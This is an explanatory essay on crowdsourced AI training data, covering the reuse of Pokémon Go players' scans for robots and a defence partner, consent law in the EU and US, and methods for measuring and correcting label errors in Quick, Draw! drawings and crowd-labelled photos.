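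Niantic Spatial (2026) announced on March 10 that Coco Robotics would use its positioning system in delivery robots. Satellite positioning is often poor between tall buildings, and a robot a few metres off may stop at the wrong door. Gioino (2026), in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots*, put Coco's fleet at about 1,000 robots, in cities such as Los Angeles, Chicago and Helsinki. John Hanke, who runs Niantic Spatial, told MIT Technology Review, in *How Pokémon Go is giving delivery robots an inch-perfect view*, that making Pikachu run around realistically and moving a robot safely were the same problem. He is right about the engineering, but this makes the permission problem worse, because data collected for a harmless purpose can serve a very different one with almost no change.

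Niantic Spatial already had a more contentious deal with Vantor, a defence and intelligence supplier formerly called Maxar Intelligence. In December 2025 Vantor (2025) announced that it would combine its software for locating drones from the air with Niantic Spatial's system on the ground. The two companies wanted drones, vehicles and people to share coordinates where someone was jamming or faking satellite signals.

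This reached a wide public in June 2026 through the Dutch newspaper Trouw. NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped develop technology* (2026) and DroneXL (2026) described Trouw's report in English. Both put the number of scans at about 30 billion, but that must be the number of images, since 30 billion scans at a million a week would have taken more than 500 years.

Vantor told Trouw that it would not use Pokémon Go data, but did not say whether the model it planned to deploy had been trained on the scans. Niantic Spatial told Kotaku that the agreement was at a very early stage and that "sharing this data is not part of the agreement". It also said that scans had helped train its models, and that the models were "not a copy of or a means of accessing the underlying scans".

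Despite these statements, Vantor could benefit from the players' work without receiving a single video, because Niantic Spatial supplies the model for the joint system and says that players' scans helped to train its models. It is unclear how much Vantor would benefit, and nobody has published a measurement. Niantic Spatial told Trouw that the scans had trained an "early version", and told Gioino that the model increasingly learns from data that its business customers generate. Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at TU Delft, told Trouw that the system would never have developed so quickly without the players. McClendon's description of player data as "very high-quality ground training data" gives Van den Hoven's claim some support.

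None of these reports describes a military drone or robot that already uses the joint system. The A.V. Club (2026) corrected an article that said the game's data had trained drones. Mein-MMO's *Pokémon GO quietly removes an annoying feature in the game* (2026) reported that the scan tasks disappeared with the new season in June. Niantic Spatial said this was part of the planned move to Scopely.

### Whether the players agreed

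Niantic Spatial says players submitted scans voluntarily, opted into the feature, and accepted the terms and privacy policy of the time. This is a better defence than many operators could offer, because scanning was a separate task with an obvious button, and players could skip both the task and its rewards.

Others think the players were misled. Van den Hoven said they had been fooled, and Popular Science's *‘Pokémon Go’ players unknowingly trained delivery robots with 30 billion images* described data collected for one purpose and quietly repurposed years later. Iris Muis, a data-ethics expert at Utrecht University, told the Dutch press that users cannot picture how a company might use their data in the future. Floris De Hingh, a player since 2016, told Trouw he had thought he was just playing a game. He had scanned his own apartment, although Niantic Spatial describes the scans as showing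 public points of interest. He is only one player, and nobody seems to have surveyed the people who scanned.

The two sides are partly talking about different permissions. Players knew that they were filming a place for a map, so "unknowingly" is too strong. But from 2020 to 2023 Niantic told them the purpose was better AR for its users, which does not cover delivery robots or drones. Players could have foreseen the wider uses only from November 2024, and only if they read the company's blog or the technology press. Those who scanned in 2025 had a broader notice, but it was too vague for them to know what the recipient would build.

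| | Quick, Draw! | Pokémon Go scans, 2020–2023 | Pokémon Go scans from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator keeps | drawings; no mention of timing or country | short videos with location data, no sound | the same, but another company keeps them |
| Purpose | teaching the network; machine learning research | 3D maps for new AR experiences | 3D maps "and related technologies and services" |
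| Who else gets it | the public | no recipient named for the videos | an unnamed "Third-Party Service" |
| Withdrawal | no mention | player can switch scanning off | player can switch it off for future uploads |

### The law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 6 requires operators to have a legal ground for using it. The two grounds that matter most for training on user input are consent and legitimate interest. Operators sometimes argue instead that they need the data to provide the service the user signed up for. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, has advised since 2019 that this argument generally does not cover improving a service.

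Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count, and withdrawing has to be as easy as agreeing. Consent would probably not be freely given if a game refused to start until the player agreed to training, or if a website made visitors label pictures before letting them in.

An operator that relies on legitimate interest does not have to ask users for permission. It must have a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against users' rights. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the Board advised regulators to consider whether users could reasonably expect the training. The operator must still notify users, who have the right to object. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne declined to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interest to train on adults' public posts. The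 fast-track ruling gave weight to Meta's advance notice and objection form. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating in the GDPR that legitimate interest can be a ground for AI development.

Article 5 requires an operator to specify its purposes when it collects data, and bars later uses that are incompatible with them. Under Article 6(4), compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which people gave the data, and the consequences for them. Scientific research counts as compatible if the operator takes suitable safeguards, a rule that would help Google with the Quick, Draw! drawings. If the original legal ground was consent, the Board advises asking again unless another ground fits the new use better. In any case, the operator has to inform people before the new use begins.

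The GDPR applies to the scans only if they are personal data. If they are, there seems to be a strong case for asking European players again before training anything for robots, because Niantic relied on consent for the scans. Niantic wrote in 2020 that it collected no personal data with them. That is plausible for a blurred video of a fountain with no account attached, but much less plausible for a video of somebody's living room that includes the location.

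By 2025 Niantic described the recordings as "pseudonymized", with the additional identifiers held separately, where it had earlier promised to "anonymize" them. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data is still personal data for the company that can reconnect it to people. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that such data may not be personal data for a recipient that cannot realistically do so. The court added that the company collecting the data must still tell people about the recipient. Describing a category of recipient can be enough, so leaving the "Third-Party Service" unnamed may well be lawful.

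De Hingh objects to having contributed to a war, whether or not anyone can recognise him in the videos. Data protection law gives him little help with this because it deals mainly with identifiable people, and a perfectly anonymous scan can still help to guide a drone.

### The law in the United States, and children

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so much depends on what a company promised. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has long treated some changes to terms as both. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, for renting out customers' data after rewriting a policy that had promised not to. The company settled. In February 2024 the FTC warned that quietly changing terms to allow AI training on data people had already given could be unfair or deceptive.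 A settlement and a warning are weaker than a court ruling, but the safe course is to leave old data under the old promise or get express agreement to the new one.

Niantic's 2025 terms instead let the company post new terms on its site or in the app, and anyone who keeps playing accepts them. For videos that players upload afterwards, this is probably an ordinary contract question. But using videos from 2020 for a purpose that the 2020 promise didn't cover is much closer to what the FTC has objected to.

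Stricter rules apply to children under 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule requires operators to get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting a child's personal information. It covers operators of services aimed at children and operators who know that a user is a child. The FTC amended the rule in 2025, and operators have had to comply with most of the changes since April 22, 2026. Operators must now let parents consent to collection without consenting to disclosure to other companies, unless that disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated that disclosing children's data to train AI is not integral, so it requires separate consent. Operators may no longer keep children's data indefinitely.

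The rule's list of personal information includes a video showing a child's face and a location precise enough to identify the street, but not a sketch of a duck. An operator that let children scan landmarks and sent the videos to a separate mapping company would therefore need the parents' separate consent. Niantic's terms require parents to give verified consent before a child can play, and that consent applies only to the service they gave it for.

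Teachers use Quick, Draw! and similar games in class, where no parent is present to give consent. FTC guidance lets a school consent for parents, but only for the school's educational use and not for commercial purposes. The FTC proposed a school exception in the amended rule but left it out of the final version. A teacher therefore cannot authorise training a commercial model on pupils' personal data. The simplest solution for an operator is a classroom mode that either needs no accounts and stores nothing that identifies a child, or does not keep the contributions at all.

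In the EU, an online service that relies on consent must get it from a parent for children under 16, although member states may lower that age to 13.

### Whether a notice is enough

The least demanding standard treats accepting the terms as permission. It lets an operator plan and treats adults as responsible for what they sign, but acceptance is weak evidence that they knew what they were agreeing to, because people rarely read terms. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 university students to join an invented social network. Its terms allowed it to share data with the US National Security Agency and required users to hand over their first-born child, and 98% of the students missed these clauses.

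Asking a separate question at the moment of contribution works better, because the person is already thinking about the video or drawing. Pokémon Go did this, but players still got angry because the purpose they had agreed to later changed. The operator can ask separately about each use, such as improving this game, building the company's other products, or passing data to other companies. It can also rule out some uses. A promise not to supply scans, or models trained on them, to military customers would have answered De Hingh's complaint, but it would also have made the map less valuable.

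Asking again is difficult when contributors have left. De Hingh had stopped playing more than a year before the news came out. Niantic's promise not to tie videos to accounts protected players' privacy, but it would also make it hard to find out who recorded a given set of videos. An operator can at least store each contribution with the version of the notice that applied and the uses the contributor allowed. It can then leave out contributions whose permissions do not cover a new use.

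Some economists object that asking permission still treats the data as a gift. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that companies treat user data as capital the companies create by observing people, even though users do much of the work. They expect this to give users too little reason to supply good data and to leave most of the gains with a few large companies. Their argument fits scanning unusually well, because players walked around statues with a camera when asked, which is recognisably work.

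Payments to contributors would be small. Gioino reports that the model learned from hundreds of millions of scans. If Niantic Spatial had paid out its entire $250 million in starting money for 200 million of them, each would have earned $1.25. A player with 20 scans would get $25, which is more than the in-game items were worth but still a small sum. Payment also attracts people who want to produce as many scans as possible, so the operator has to spend more on checking them. Nor does it resolve objections to how the scans are used, because a player who opposes a war may not want to sell scans for use in it at any price.

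A single contributor has almost no bargaining power, because if one player refuses to film a fountain, another will. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses a related problem, in which one person's data reveals information about others, which lowers the price of everyone's data. *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (Lanier and Weyl, 2018) proposes organisations that would negotiate with companies on behalf of many contributors, somewhat like unions. A group could bargain over how the data is used as well as over payment.

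In August 2021, after an organised boycott by Pokémon Go players, Niantic restored the longer distance from which they could reach PokéStops. Every player had noticed the shorter distance at once and could respond by not playing. The use of data is much harder to notice, and by the time Trouw reported on the Vantor deal, the scanning was already ending. No law obliges an operator to negotiate with its contributors as a group. For a small recognition app, a panel of regular users with a say over new uses of their data would be easier to set up than a union, but it would work only if the operator agreed to be bound by its decisions.

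### Opt-in and opt-out

Whichever question the operator asks, the preset answer strongly affects how many people agree. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to be contacted, while 96% ended up on the list when they had to tick a box to avoid it. The gap might be smaller for something people care about more than survey invitations. Even so, an operator with 96% participation under an opt-out should not conclude that 96% of its users approve.

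Developers of large chat assistants mostly rely on opt-outs. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large US developers and found that all appeared to train on users' chats by default. OpenAI, for example, lets ChatGPT users turn this off, but does not train on its business customers' data unless they choose to share it.

Until August 2025, Anthropic generally did not train on consumer chats. When it changed this policy, it asked existing users to decide whether to allow training before the new terms took effect, and applied the change only to new or resumed chats, as the FTC's position on old data would suggest. But the training switch in the pop-up window was already set to "on", so a user who clicked the large "Accept" button without looking agreed to the training. In the EU a preset switch does not count as consent,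 so an operator using one would have to rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis.

Asking users to opt in leaves the operator with less data, though the loss often matters less than the operator expects. If only 2% of Quick, Draw! players had agreed to contribute, and had drawn about as much as the others, Google would still have had 52 million of its 2.6 billion recognised drawings, about as many as it published. A plant app with only three photos of a rare orchid, however, needs all of them. People who opt in may also differ from those who don't, for instance by being keener or more skilled, so a model trained only on their contributions may do worse for everyone else. More users would probably agree if the app asked them after showing a result, and said plainly what the photo would train, than if it put a box on the sign-up page.

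## Measuring the errors that haste and lack of skill leave in the data

An operator with every permission in order may still have a poor training set. In Quick, Draw! the prompt word becomes the label whatever the player draws, and the player has 20 seconds, a mouse or a fingertip, and often no talent for drawing. Deselaers and Walker sorted the resulting examples into four kinds:

- Correct: the player drew the word, and the network recognised the drawing only after the player had finished.
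- Correct but incomplete: the network recognised the drawing before the player had finished, sometimes when only a fraction of it was there.
- Correct but not recognised: the player drew the right thing and the network never guessed it. Some players respond by adding detail, and others scribble the drawing out and try again.
- Incorrect: the player had a different concept in mind, as with the saws under "see saw".

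Google has not published how many drawings are of each kind. Deselaers and Walker say only that incomplete drawings are "probably fairly common" among the recognised ones. The recognised flag does not separate the kinds. It is true for correct drawings, finished or unfinished, and can be true or false for incorrect ones, since the network accepted some players' written words. *Quick, Stat!* describes an attempt to learn more by training a network to score drawings, but only for mountains, books and whales.

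### Wrong, unfinished or badly drawn

A drawing of a saw made for the prompt "see saw" has the wrong label. The operator can relabel it "saw" or discard it, and a clearer prompt, such as "see-saw in a playground", would prevent some of these mistakes. Giving players more time would not help, because those who misunderstood the prompt would still draw a saw.

A drawing of two wheels and a bar labeled "bicycle" has the right label but is incomplete. Changing the label would create an error. The operator can let players finish their drawings, or use the incomplete ones only for a model that has to guess from partial input.

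A player may carefully finish a drawing of a dog that still looks like a cow. More time or a better input device may help, but some people can't draw dogs. Whether to keep the drawing depends on whether the model will have to recognize similar ones later.

The cow-like dog is also a problem when counting label errors. The prompt word is what the player meant to draw, but a person who checks the drawing later reports what it looks like. If a label error is a label that does not match what people see, this drawing's label counts as an error, even though the player did what the game asked.

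Some drawings look wrong only because they show a less common version of the thing. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) points out that the drawings in one Quick, Draw! category all relate to the word but may not show the same visual concept. Under "phone", Pera and colleagues found landline telephones and several kinds of smartphone. When they ranked groups of drawings by visual similarity to pizza slices, triangles came first and whole pizzas came 284th. A check that relies on resemblance could easily mistake a good drawing of a pizza slice for a mislabelled triangle.

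The same distinctions apply to photos. In a plant app, a user may enter the wrong species, photograph a leaf when only the flower would identify the plant, or take a blurred picture. The operator would correct the wrong name and ask for another photo if the flower was missing. A blurred picture with the right name may be worth keeping, because other users will also take blurred pictures.

### Finding suspect labels with confident learning

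Having five people look at each of the 50 million public drawings for five seconds would cost about $2.5 million at $7.20 an hour. It is much cheaper to have a program pick out the suspicious drawings and show people only a sample of those. The best-known method for this is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*. It needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works for drawings, photos, sound or text.

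1. Get a prediction for every example from a model that has not trained on that example. The usual way is cross-validation: split the data into parts, train on all but one, predict the part left out, and repeat until every part has had its turn. A model that had already seen a drawing with its label might simply have memorised the wrong answer.
2. For each category $j$, work out how confident the model usually is about examples with that label. This average becomes the category's threshold:

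$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x),$$

where $X_j$ is the set of examples with the label $j$ and $\hat{p}(j \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to category $j$ for example $x$.

3. Count each example with label $i$ as probably belonging to category $j$ if its probability for $j$ reaches $t_j$. If several categories pass, take the most probable one. If none passes, leave the example out of the count.
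4. Scale the counts for each label up to the number of examples that have it. The share of the scaled counts in which $i$ and $j$ differ is the estimated share of wrong labels.
5. For each example, subtract the highest probability for any other category from the probability for its own label. Flag the examples with the lowest results, as many as the estimate calls for.

In an invented example, 1,000 drawings have the label "see saw". The model gives them an average probability of 0.60 for "see saw", and it gives drawings labelled "saw" an average of 0.80 for "saw". These averages are the thresholds for counting a drawing as a see-saw or a saw. One of the 1,000 drawings gets 0.85 for "saw" and 0.10 for "see saw", so it counts as a probable saw. Another gets 0.70 for "saw" and 0.25 for "see saw". The model's best guess is still a saw, but the drawing is left out of the count because neither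 probability reaches its threshold. If 720 drawings count as see-saws, 80 as saws and 200 as neither, scaling the 800 counted drawings up to 1,000 gives an estimate of 100 saws mislabelled as see-saws.

Separate thresholds matter because a model often assigns higher probabilities to some categories than to others. If it tends to overestimate the probability of "saw", drawings labeled "saw" will get high probabilities too. The threshold for "saw" will then rise, and a drawing labeled "see-saw" will need a higher probability of "saw" to be counted as a mislabeled saw.

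The method assumes that every example has one true category on the list, but scribbles and written words belong to none of the 345 categories. It also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category and not on the particular drawing. This is reasonable for saws, which are more likely to appear under "see saw" than under "duck". It is less reasonable for hasty drawings, because a dog drawn in four seconds is easier to mistake for a cow than one drawn carefully.

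A model also gives a low probability to the correct label of a drawing it can't interpret, and its output doesn't distinguish this case from a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the label errors that confident learning found and those that people recognised. An operator should therefore check flagged examples before deleting any.

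### The 10.12% estimate

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets and asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to check the examples it flagged. Quick, Draw! had the highest error rate, at 10.12%, compared with 5.83% for ImageNet, a collection of photos, and 0.15% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

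The team used cross-validation to run a network over all 50,426,266 public drawings, and confident learning flagged 6,825,383 of them, or 13.5%, as possibly mislabelled. The team then showed a random sample of 2,500 flagged drawings to five workers each. Each worker saw the drawing next to clear examples of the prompt word and of the network's best alternative category, and said whether it showed one, the other, both or neither. The team counted the label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose the prompt word alone.

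By this rule, 1,870 of the 2,500 labels were wrong. Applying the same share to all the flagged drawings gives the estimate:

$$6{,}825{,}383 \times \frac{1{,}870}{2{,}500} \approx 5{,}105{,}386, \qquad \frac{5{,}105{,}386}{50{,}426{,}266} \approx 10.12\%.$$

The sample of 2,500 drawings was large enough that chance in picking them moves the result by only about a quarter of a percentage point either way. The workers' wages for this sample come to about $125 at the team's pay rate and its estimate of five seconds per answer, so even a small operator could afford the same check.

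The 1,870 are a mixture, as the workers' answers show:

| What most of the five workers chose | Drawings | Share of the 1,870 | Scaled to the whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| the network's alternative | 1,047 | 56% | 5.7% |
| no answer had a majority | 563 | 30% | 3.0% |
| neither category | 240 | 13% | 1.3% |
| both categories | 20 | 1% | 0.1% |

Drawings for which most workers chose the alternative are the easiest to repair, because the operator already has a better label. This group includes saws labeled "see saw", but also drawings like the dog that looks like a cow, where the player drew the right thing badly.

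Where the workers could not agree, the drawing was most likely unfinished or clumsy, and the prompt word may well be right. Deleting all of these drawings would remove many hard but correct examples. "Neither" covers scribbles, written words and deliberate mischief, as well as drawings of a third category that the workers could not choose. The 20 drawings in which people saw both categories hardly count as errors, since the prompt word did apply.

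On this evidence, about 10% of the drawings do not clearly show the prompt word to most people, and a little over half of those clearly show something else. This does not mean that one player in ten drew the wrong thing.

The 10.12% is also a lower bound, because nobody checked the 43.6 million drawings that the program had not flagged. To see how much this might matter, the team had experts examine about 1,900 ImageNet photos for an average of 67 seconds each. The experts found errors in 41% of the flagged photos and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because far more photos were unflagged, the estimated error rate for ImageNet rose from 6% to nearly 20%.

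The increase for Quick, Draw! would probably be smaller. In more than half of the unflagged ImageNet errors, the photo contained two things that both deserved a label, which rarely happens in a doodle of one object. Excluding those cases, the experts found errors in 6.9% of unflagged photos. The same rate in the unflagged drawings would add 3 million errors and bring the overall error rate to about 16%. This estimate is only illustrative, because photos and doodles have different kinds of errors. Checking a random sample of a few thousand unflagged drawings would provide a measured rate.

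The check can also flag correct labels. Three or more workers agreed with the original label for 630 of the 2,500 flagged drawings, so about one flag in four was a false alarm. On CIFAR-10, four in five were. Northcutt and colleagues looked through such cases and found that the method tended to fail on cropped objects and odd viewpoints, such as an aeroplane seen from inside the cockpit. It could also wrongly flag a campfire that a player drew from above.

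### How much a time limit costs

None of this separates the effect of the time limit from that of the player's skill. Doing so requires giving people different amounts of time at random. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) did this in a collection of about 90,000 sketches by 5,563 paid participants in the United States. Each participant drew 16 everyday objects under a randomly assigned limit of 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds, so differences in skill between the groups should average out. Before each sketch, participants saw a colour photo of the object with its name, and they were asked to make the sketch as recognisable as they could.

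To test the sketches, the team asked 1,709 people, 579 of whom had also drawn some, to type what they thought the sketches showed. Each person saw 64 of the 8,192 sketches, none of them their own, and could enter up to five guesses for each. A menu completed their words from a list of 1,854 possible answers. At least 12 people judged each sketch.

The table sets their results beside a later measurement by Park and colleagues, who had image models judge SEVA sketches from six categories.

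| Time limit | Share of people's answers that were right | Models' mean probability for the right category |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 0.17 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 0.37 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 0.64 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 0.75 |

Each doubling of the drawing time raised people's accuracy by five or six percentage points, and the gain showed no sign of levelling off at 32 seconds. With more time, people drew more strokes and viewers disagreed less about what they saw. Wrong answers also came closer in meaning to the right one. Mukherjee and colleagues scored this closeness on a scale where answers spread evenly over all the labels would score about 0.5, and the score rose from 0.63 at 4 seconds to 0.79 at 32.

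The people in the experiment had 1,854 answers to choose from, compared with 345 categories in the game, and could not know that only 128 of the answers were in use. The figure of about 15% therefore does not mean that people, or the network, would recognise only that share of Quick, Draw! drawings. Random guessing would have been right about once in 1,854 tries, so even 3.1% is far better than chance.

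Mukherjee and colleagues also scored strictly, pooling all the answers and taking the share that named exactly the right object. Somebody who typed "dog", "wolf" and "fox" for a dog contributed one right answer and two wrong ones. In Quick, Draw! the network also makes several guesses, but one correct guess wins the round.

The drawings differ as well, because people in the experiment had just seen a photo and could use the whole time, whereas a player has only a word and has to stop when the network guesses it. The models' much higher numbers in the table show how much the result depends on who judges and what the alternatives are. Only the direction of the effect carries over to the game. People draw less recognisable things when they have less time, and a few seconds matter a lot when the time limit is short.

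### Slower collections compared

Park and colleagues also compared Quick, Draw! with two collections of more careful drawings. TU-Berlin is an older set of 20,000 sketches in 250 categories, and CommonSketch is their own set, with 60 to 80 seconds per drawing. The probability that general-purpose image models gave to the right category averaged 0.29 for Quick, Draw!, 0.62 for TU-Berlin and 0.86 for CommonSketch.

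The average of 0.29 is a poor guide to the typical doodle. The most common value for Quick, Draw! was 0.02, and the values were widely spread. Many drawings must have scored close to zero, which means the models barely recognised them, while a smaller number must have scored close to one.

Park and colleagues blame the game's early stop and its time limit. This is plausible, and SEVA's results support the part about the time limit. But the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the time limit, because CommonSketch differs in nearly every other way. Its volunteers used a pen and tablet, and its sketches had already passed a caption check by GPT-4o before other image models scored them. A fair test of the game's rules would give the same people the same device and vary only whether the round stops early.

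The judges in this comparison had also not trained specially on doodles, and a model that has can do better. When Greydanus filtered the public drawings for *PenGPT*, 20.0 million of the 50.4 million passed his first checks, which included the recognised flag. His small classifier, trained on Quick, Draw! itself, accepted 14.1 million of these and rejected the other 30%, although the game's network had recognised all of them. Some disagreement is natural, because the game's network needed only one correct guess while the player was drawing, and the classifier judged the finished record.

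Greydanus also had a vision-language model rate drawings from 1 to 10 for how recognisable, complete and well proportioned they were. He told it not to reward detail for its own sake. Random Quick, Draw! drawings averaged 3.9. The 252,148 he kept averaged 6.2 and scored higher than the random ones in 99% of the 160 categories he compared. The scores measure how well people drew, so a low score is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

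An operator who stores timings can sort many drawings before anyone looks at them. If the network recognised a drawing after four seconds, the drawing is probably unfinished and its label probably right. If a player stopped after one stroke with time left, they probably gave up. The drawings worth showing to people are those in which the player kept going for the full 20 seconds without success, because these may be mislabelled, clumsy or good.

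### Skill, age and the device

People also differ in how well they draw, and much of the evidence on this comes from children. For *Parallel developmental changes in children’s production and recognition of line drawings*, Long, Fan and colleagues (2024) put a touchscreen tablet in a children's museum. A recorded experimenter asked children to draw things such as a couch, a rabbit or a piano with a finger, in at most 30 seconds each. They analysed 37,770 drawings of 48 things from 8,084 sessions with children aged two to ten.

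To measure how recognisable the drawings were, the team fed them to a network trained on photos, then trained a simple classifier on the network's output. In a subset with equal numbers from each category, the classifier identified 38.6% of the drawings correctly, compared with 2% for guessing. Accuracy rose steadily with the children's age.

Better hand control explains some of the rise. Before drawing, the children had traced a square and an irregular shape, and those who traced well also made drawings that were easier to recognise. But age still made about as much difference after the team allowed for tracing skill, drawing time, number of strokes and amount of ink. Older children included more of the parts that identify a thing, such as handles on cups and wheels on cars. But many young children drew rabbits that had ears and still could not be recognised as rabbits.

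Among these children, time spent on a drawing made almost no difference. This need not contradict SEVA, because the children chose how long to draw, and a child may take longer because the drawing is going well or because it is going badly. SEVA set time limits at random, so of the two studies only SEVA shows the effect of cutting a drawing short. For the same reason, an operator may find in the logs that slower players do no better, but a longer time limit could still help.

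Practice mattered less than one might expect. The team asked 50 parents how often their children drew each thing. Children's drawings of ice cream were among the easiest to recognise, though parents said their children rarely drew it. The classifier often confused their drawings of dogs, which they drew much more often, with similar animals. Some categories are harder to draw than others, so an error rate for a whole collection hides large differences between categories.

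Many of the failed drawings still contained useful information. When the classifier chose the wrong category, it still chose one of the right broad type more often than chance, an animal for an animal or a large object for a large object. It often classified unrecognisable drawings of octopuses as spiders. A filter that deletes every misclassified drawing also deletes this information, and it deletes more of it from the youngest contributors.

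Long and colleagues did remove about a quarter of the drawings they collected, but they used a different test. They wanted to exclude blank screens, pure scribbles and written words, and they told reviewers that an unrecognisable drawing could still be valid. One of the researchers screened the first batch and rejected 16%. For the rest, at least two people outside the team looked at each drawing, and one objection was enough to reject it, which removed about 29%. The batches differed, so the rule may not explain the whole increase, but an operator reporting an error rate should say how many people had to object for a drawing to be rejected.

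The researchers also had trouble knowing who had drawn what. Some two-year-olds drew suspiciously well, so the team added a question about whether anyone else had helped. Parents or other children had interfered in 719 of 11,797 later sessions (6%), but many parents never answered the question.

Quick, Draw! does not ask players their age. Pera and colleagues note that neither a player's age nor the drawing device is available, even in their much larger set. Classes of schoolchildren play the game, so some of its crude drawings are surely by children, but nobody outside Google can separate them from those of hurried adults. An operator that asks for ages can become subject to the American parental-consent rules.

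Recording the device is easier, and it may matter as much. None of these studies tests the natural assumption that people draw better with a finger than with a mouse. In SEVA, 90% of participants used a mouse or trackpad, 7% a touchscreen and under 2% a stylus. Mukherjee and colleagues did not compare these groups' results and suggested the question for later research. The children in Long and colleagues' study all used fingers, and CommonSketch's volunteers all used pens. Asking the same people to draw the same things on a phone and a laptop, in random order, would settle the question. Comparing phone users with laptop users in a game's logs would not, because someone on a phone may also be younger, on a bus or less interested.

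### When hurried drawings are the right data

All these measurements treat a hasty drawing as a defect. A designer of Quick, Draw! could reasonably object that the live network has to guess from hasty drawings. A network trained only on careful drawings would do poorly in the game because cleaning had removed the hasty ones from its training data.

The objection is right about unfinished and clumsy drawings. Training examples should be judged by how closely they resemble what future users will draw, including users in other countries and on other devices, not by how neat they are or whether image models can name them. SEVA's 3.1% for four-second sketches is not a reason to discard such sketches if the model will have to handle them.

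The argument doesn't extend as easily to wrong labels. Deselaers and Walker invited outsiders to train on the game's own drawings, errors included, but Google's test used labels that people had assigned by hand. The two warned that the test drawings came "from a different distribution". Contestants had to learn from the game's data without reproducing its errors, which is a separate training problem.

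Whether a saw drawn for "see saw" counts as an error depends on how the network is used. In the game, the network has to guess the word on the player's screen. If enough players draw a saw when they see "see saw", then "see saw" is a sensible second guess for a drawing of a saw, and training on those examples will help the network guess correctly. In AutoDraw, a person who has drawn a saw almost certainly wants a neater saw, and the same examples will lead the network to suggest a seesaw unhelpfully.

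## Weighing the answers of contributors who differ in skill and good faith

In Quick, Draw! each drawing has one label and no second opinion, so the operator has to look for label errors afterwards. A plant photo can collect opinions from several people, some of whom will be botanists, some will be guessing, and a few may be joking. When they disagree, the operator has to choose one answer to train on. It also has to decide whether to believe an answer that only one person gave.

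### Majority voting

The simplest method gives everyone one vote and takes the most common answer. Suppose that each voter is right 70% of the time and there are two possible answers. A majority of three is right if all three voters are, or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

With five voters the figure is 83.7%. The first two extra voters add 8.4 percentage points and the next two only 5.3.

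The calculation assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. Users of a plant app often don't, because they look at the same blurred photo and the same suggestion from the model. If all three voters copied one suggestion in half of the cases, and the suggestion was also right 70% of the time, their majority would be right only 74.2% of the time. If they always copied it, their majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter.

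Voters also have to be right more often than not for extra votes to help. If they can tell two similar species apart only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Having many possible answers can help, because wrong votes may be split among them. If no two wrong votes ever matched and ties were broken at random, three voters who are each right 70% of the time would together be right 84.7% of the time. In practice, wrong votes often match, because people tend to confuse a plant with the same few look-alikes.

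Giving everyone an equal vote also wastes the skill of the best contributors. If an expert who is right 95% of the time and two novices who are each right 60% of the time vote on an answer, the majority is right only 81.6% of the time, so the operator would do better to ignore the novices. When voters are independent and there are two possible answers, the best weight for a voter with accuracy $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.94 for the expert and 0.41 for each novice. But the operator needs to know each voter's accuracy to use this formula, and usually has no answer key to measure it with.

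### The Dawid–Skene method

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate people's error rates without an answer key. Lefort (2024), in *Crowdsourcing and citizen science*, describes the model behind it. Each person has a table, called a confusion matrix, with a row for every true category and a column for every answer. The entry $\pi_{k\ell}$ is the probability that the person answers $\ell$ when the truth is $k$. The method works as follows:

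1. Take the majority's answer to each question as the provisional truth.
2. Use these provisional truths to fill in everyone's table and to work out how common each category is, written $\rho_k$.
3. For each question, recalculate the probability of every category from the answers $y_j$ that people gave:

$$P(k \mid \text{answers}) \propto \rho_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,y_j}.$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

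Suppose Ann and Bob label photos as wolf or dog, and the two animals are equally common. Ann answers "wolf" for 80% of wolves and 30% of dogs. Bob has swapped the names, and answers "dog" for 90% of wolves and 20% of dogs. If Ann answers "wolf" and Bob answers "dog", majority voting gives a tie. Multiplying the rates in their tables gives wolf a score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and dog a score of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the probability that the animal is a wolf is 92%. Bob's wrong answers are useful because he is consistently wrong. Someone who answers at random has identical rows in their table and does not affect the result.

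The method's results depend on the labels it starts with. If most people make the same mistake about a category, the program starts with the wrong labels and may rate the few people who got it right as unreliable.

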